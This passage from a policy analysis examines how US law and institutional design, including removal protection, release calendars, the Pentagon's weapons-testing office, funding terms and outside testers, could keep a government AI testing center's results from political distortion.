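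The procedure can also take up to 171 days: 14 for the integrity officer to review a complaint, 120 for the committee to investigate, 30 for it to report, and seven for the officer to decide. Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after 59 days, so a tester could win a complaint and still see the test report come out too late to be useful.

Integrity policies held up poorly because the executive branch had written them and could withdraw them. The Scientific Integrity Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2026, would put the protections into law. Employees would still have to take the risk of complaining, but a new president could not abolish the rules by executive order.

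### Fixed terms and removal protection

On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. McEntarfer was about 18 months into a four-year term, but the law allowed the president to end it early. A fixed term like hers keeps a post from changing hands automatically after an election, but it doesn't protect the holder from a president who dislikes a result.

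The statistics themselves held up better. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed as commissioner in his first term, explained that staff finish compiling the figures before the commissioner sees them. The bureau also continued to publish bad news after the dismissal. In September, under an acting commissioner from the career staff, it reported that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August and that the country had lost jobs in June.

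The US center would be easier to influence than BLS, which runs the same surveys every month by established methods. The center's director can choose new models and tests each time, so a director who wanted a better result would have many more ways to get one.

Removal protection, which allows dismissal only for stated causes, is supposed to prevent this kind of pressure. In March 2025, Trump dismissed both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause, the ABA Journal reports. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

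According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president and that any official who uses that power does so on the president's behalf. It concluded that the president must be able to dismiss such officials at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from at-will dismissal. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

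The ruling doesn't settle whether Congress could protect the head of the US center from being fired. The Court held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for example by issuing binding rules or suing companies. A center that tests models with companies' consent does neither. The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head. It has previously allowed such protection for officers with limited duties and no policymaking role. The center's director might qualify, but that isn't certain.

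Giving the center more power would weaken the case for making its director hard for the president to dismiss. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would have the center license the auditors who check large AI companies, and licensing looks much more like executive power than voluntary testing does. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the center authority over companies and protecting its director.

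The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept its protection in a separate ruling on the same day. The Congressional Research Service attributes this to the bank's "distinct historical tradition". A center founded in 2023 has no such tradition. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the Court ruled narrowly and faulted the administration for not letting the dismissed governor argue her case.

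Even a valid protection would work slowly. Slaughter's case took 15 months, and the Supreme Court let her dismissal stand while it considered the case.

Congress could instead require the president to explain a dismissal. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president can remove the Pentagon's chief weapons tester but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. This requirement probably survives *Slaughter*, because the president keeps the power to dismiss. But a similar law requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for dismissing inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving either. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again.

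The Congressional Research Service suggests other options that don't limit dismissal. Congress could require Senate confirmation or give control to a commission that needs votes from both parties to act. Such a commission would make it harder for one party to control the research, but it might take months to approve a test.

A testing office could also belong to Congress, as GAO does. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether its ruling covers such agencies. The president can't dismiss the head of GAO, who has a 15-year term. But Congress could still close the testing office by defunding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

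### Release calendars

Federal statistical agencies announce the release dates of their main economic figures about a year ahead. The White House budget office has required this since 1985, and it also limits who can see the figures early. The agencies set the dates before anyone knows the results, so they can't time good or bad news around an election. Anyone can see when a report is late and ask why.

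The release calendar worked in August 2025, when the public had the jobs numbers before Trump could punish the commissioner for them. It failed that autumn, when Congress did not pass a budget in time and much of the government shut down. BLS released its September jobs report almost seven weeks late, and it never published an unemployment rate for October because nobody had interviewed households that month. The shutdown left a permanent gap in the data, but this wasn't distortion, since the work would have stopped whatever the figures were likely to show.

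An AI institute can't schedule its publications a year ahead because it doesn't know when companies will finish their models. It could instead set a publication date when each test begins, or publish a quarterly list of the tests it has started, finished and reported. If companies object to revealing that an unreleased model exists, the institute could add the test to the list once the model is released.

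### The Pentagon's weapons-testing office

The closest American precedent for an AI testing institute is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 to check that weapons work in realistic conditions before mass production. Soldiers in Vietnam had died with jammed M16 rifles, and the military had known the rifles jammed. Like AI testers, the office examines products whose makers want good results, and it has to keep some details secret. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* says it had 265 systems under oversight in September 2024 and published 47 reports that fiscal year.

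Its founding law is stronger than any of the bills for the US center. The director can see any Pentagon record needed for the work and can speak to the defense secretary without anyone's approval. The military services may comment on a draft of the annual report, but if their comments are late, the director can publish without them.

The public's access to the reports depends partly on a separate law, the U.S. Code's *Public availability of Department of Defense reports required by law*. The main protections have fared as follows:

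| Subject | What the law requires | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | A report to Congress by 31 January, with a version free of "dissemination controls" if the main one is restricted | The duty remains in force |
| Public access | The Pentagon must post reports to Congress online "to the maximum extent practicable", with exceptions for secrets and national security | The office removed links to 25 years of annual reports |
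| List of weapons under oversight | No specific duty to publish it in either law | The current list now requires a military access card |
| Staff | "Sufficient professional staff" | The Pentagon cut authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 |

The wording on dissemination controls came from an earlier dispute. Since 1994, the law had required an "unclassified version" of any classified report. In January 2022, the office released a public report but kept some findings in a second version marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that isn't classified but is still withheld from the public. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained the second version. Inside Defense reported that its findings included that F-35 fighter jets were available only 61% of the time on average.

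Congress responded in December 2022 by requiring a version that "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". The office then went back to a single public report, according to Inside Defense. The short addition to the wording closed a loophole that had let the office keep findings from the public by using a different label.

On 30 July 2026, the office further limited access by removing the links to its annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. This concern is reasonable for future reports but much less convincing for reports that had been online for up to 25 years, because foreign governments had presumably already downloaded them.

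POGO found that the reports were still at their old web addresses on 17 August, and it compiled its own archive. Losing the oversight list may matter more, because it shows outsiders which weapons the office is supposed to check. Without it, they may not notice if the office stops reporting on a troubled program. A Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports would be public.

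POGO argues that the removal appears to violate federal law. Its case is fairly strong, because Congress required a version that anyone could distribute, and requiring an access card restricts who can read it. But the Pentagon could respond that the law on the annual report requires the office to send that version only to Congress. The law on posting reports also lets the defense secretary withhold information for national security, and it sets no minimum time for a report to stay online. Defense News reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the Pentagon for an explanation by 26 August.

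The staff cuts probably did more harm than the missing links. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and sometimes lacked expertise in the weapons they oversaw. They told GAO that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented problems. With fewer people to find faults, the office may tell the public less even if it follows every publication rule.

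Congress rejected an attempt to abolish the office in the 1990s and a later proposal to require it to avoid slowing weapons programs. The office's law worked fairly well for about 40 years, but it did not prevent a defense secretary from cutting most of the office's civilian staff.

### Precise wording and longer funding

The weapons-testing law shows how much a safeguard's wording can matter. An early version required the office to send Congress certain reports with "precisely the same content" as the defense secretary had received, so nobody could soften a finding for Congress without breaking that rule. A phrase such as "sufficient professional staff" is much weaker, because an official can always say that 30 people are sufficient. A minimum number of staff, or a minimum share of the department's testing budget, would have been harder to evade.

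Congress can also state that a kind of research is permitted, as it did for gun research in 2018. Such a clause requires no spending, but it is most useful when someone already has the money and the will to do the research.

Because AI changes so fast, a law that listed the exact tests an institute must run would soon force it to waste time on tests that had become too easy. Congress would do better to be precise about deadlines, staff and publication, and let the people who run the tests choose them.

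Longer funding terms give researchers time to finish a study even if an early result angers a legislator. PCORI, the institute that compares medical treatments, gets most of its money from a fee on health insurance and from automatic Treasury payments. In 2019, Congress renewed this arrangement for ten years. An annual spending committee can still propose a rider or take the money back, but PCORI doesn't need the committee's approval every year to stay open.

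Advance funding did not protect public broadcasting once the president and both houses of Congress wanted to end its support. Congress had funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead since the 1970s, partly to protect stations from political pressure. This worked for almost 50 years, but in July 2025, at the president's request, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation shut down.

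An agency's own leaders can also refuse money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funds from the Federal Reserve, which had protected it from hostile legislators because its budget doesn't depend on a yearly vote. But in February 2025, a hostile acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter.

Longer funding periods also make it harder for legislators to fix a body that does bad work. Three-year funding would be a sensible compromise for an AI institute, because it would cover most studies from start to finish and still bring the institute back before Congress fairly often.

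### Can a second source fill the gap?

If one government withholds a result, someone else may publish it. This safeguard works best when the other source doesn't depend on the same officials for permission or the same companies for access. Many of the available sources depend on at least one of them.

| Second source | Can it test unreleased models? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The UK institute | Yes, if the company agrees | British ministers and the companies |
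| Joint US and UK tests | Yes, if the company agrees | Both governments and the companies |
| University researchers | Rarely | Often federal grants; companies for access |
| Nonprofit testers | Sometimes | Donors, and companies for access |
| GAO | No, but it can audit the testers | Congress, and agencies' permission to publish restricted information |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Governments' support and other people's research |

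The US center and the UK institute have a formal agreement to share research and model testing, according to Transformer. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out despite the reported halt to the center's reports. But a joint test is less independent than two separate ones, since both teams may use the same method and make the same mistake. The two institutes also rely on the same few American companies for access to unreleased models. If one of those companies withdrew from testing altogether, neither government could replace the lost results.

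Other countries' institutes have run joint tests too, through an international network founded in November 2024. These exercises mostly used models that anyone could obtain. They are useful for checking whether two teams get the same result from the same test, but the public learns little from them about models that companies haven't released.

Nonprofit testers can publish without a minister's permission, but a company may have to approve what they publish. METR, a nonprofit in California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report because the company had shared sensitive information. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the arrangement still gave OpenAI control over publication. The consent clause in H.R. 9363 might give companies similar control over publication of the US center's tests.

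Donors can influence a field too. Several AI safety organizations depend heavily on one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. It is also the main funder of Transformer, the news site that has reported on the center's lack of money and influence. There's no sign that Coefficient Giving changed any of that reporting, but two organizations with the same funder aren't fully independent sources.

Hundreds of university groups can test a model once its weights are public, but many universities depend on NSF funding, and NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025. A government that restricts its own institute may therefore restrict universities at the same time. Foreign universities are a better check on this pressure.

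GAO's independence from the president has not always been enough to get its work published. In July 2026, the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35, saying it contained controlled unclassified information, according to Responsible Statecraft. GAO could presumably still inform Congress, but the public couldn't read the report. An auditor of the US center could face the same problem if the Commerce Department had the right to restrict what the auditor published.

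In the International AI Safety Report, more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarize existing research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. About 30 governments nominated advisers, but the experts had the final say over the text. The report depends on the UK institute for the staff who organize the work.

The United States, the most important AI country, supported the report's first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second in February 2026. The experts published it anyway, which makes the report a useful check on how any one government summarizes the evidence. But it can't make up for missing tests, because its writers don't run their own and can't cite unpublished results.

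The White House has also ordered its own report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers, as ABC News reported in November 2026. The council may do careful work, but the president chooses its members and asked for the report, so the council would be a poor check on the center if the White House were pressuring the center.

None of the sources in the table can force a company to hand over an unreleased model, so before release, a government institute with honest publication rules is hard to replace.

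### Which safeguard protects which stage

Almost every safeguard takes some power from elected officials, but fixed publication rules take less than removal protection does. Under these rules, officials lose only the power to decide afterwards which results the public sees. The rules are therefore easier to justify, and they don't conflict with *Slaughter*.

These safeguards can't protect a study that never starts, so an institute needs some protection at each of the four points where distortion can enter.

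| Point of entry | Safeguard | How it has held | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions researchers ask | A legal duty to test certain models, with money for several years | Permission alone did little for gun research; advance funding protected public broadcasting until 2025 | Elected officials can't quickly move money to a new priority |
| Which questions researchers ask | Removal protection for the director | The Supreme Court struck it down for the FTC; its use for lower officials is uncertain | Voters can't hold the government responsible for a director it can't replace |
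| Which methods they use | Methods fixed and published before the test, with outside review | BLS continued to report bad news after its commissioner's dismissal | Testers adapt more slowly to new models, and officials have less say over urgent work |
| Which results the institute releases | Dates set in advance and a public version of every report | The jobs report came out on time in August 2025 but not during the shutdown; the weapons-testing office removed its links in 2026 | Some results may help attackers; officials lose control over timing |
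| How officials summarize the results | A right for scientists to correct summaries | NIST's 2024 policy included a right to review some documents, but the 2025 order replaced that policy after 14 months | Clearance takes longer, and ministers have less control over what their departments say |
| How officials summarize the results | Independent reports from other countries or groups | The International AI Safety Report continued without US backing | Readers may get conflicting advice from experts they didn't elect |
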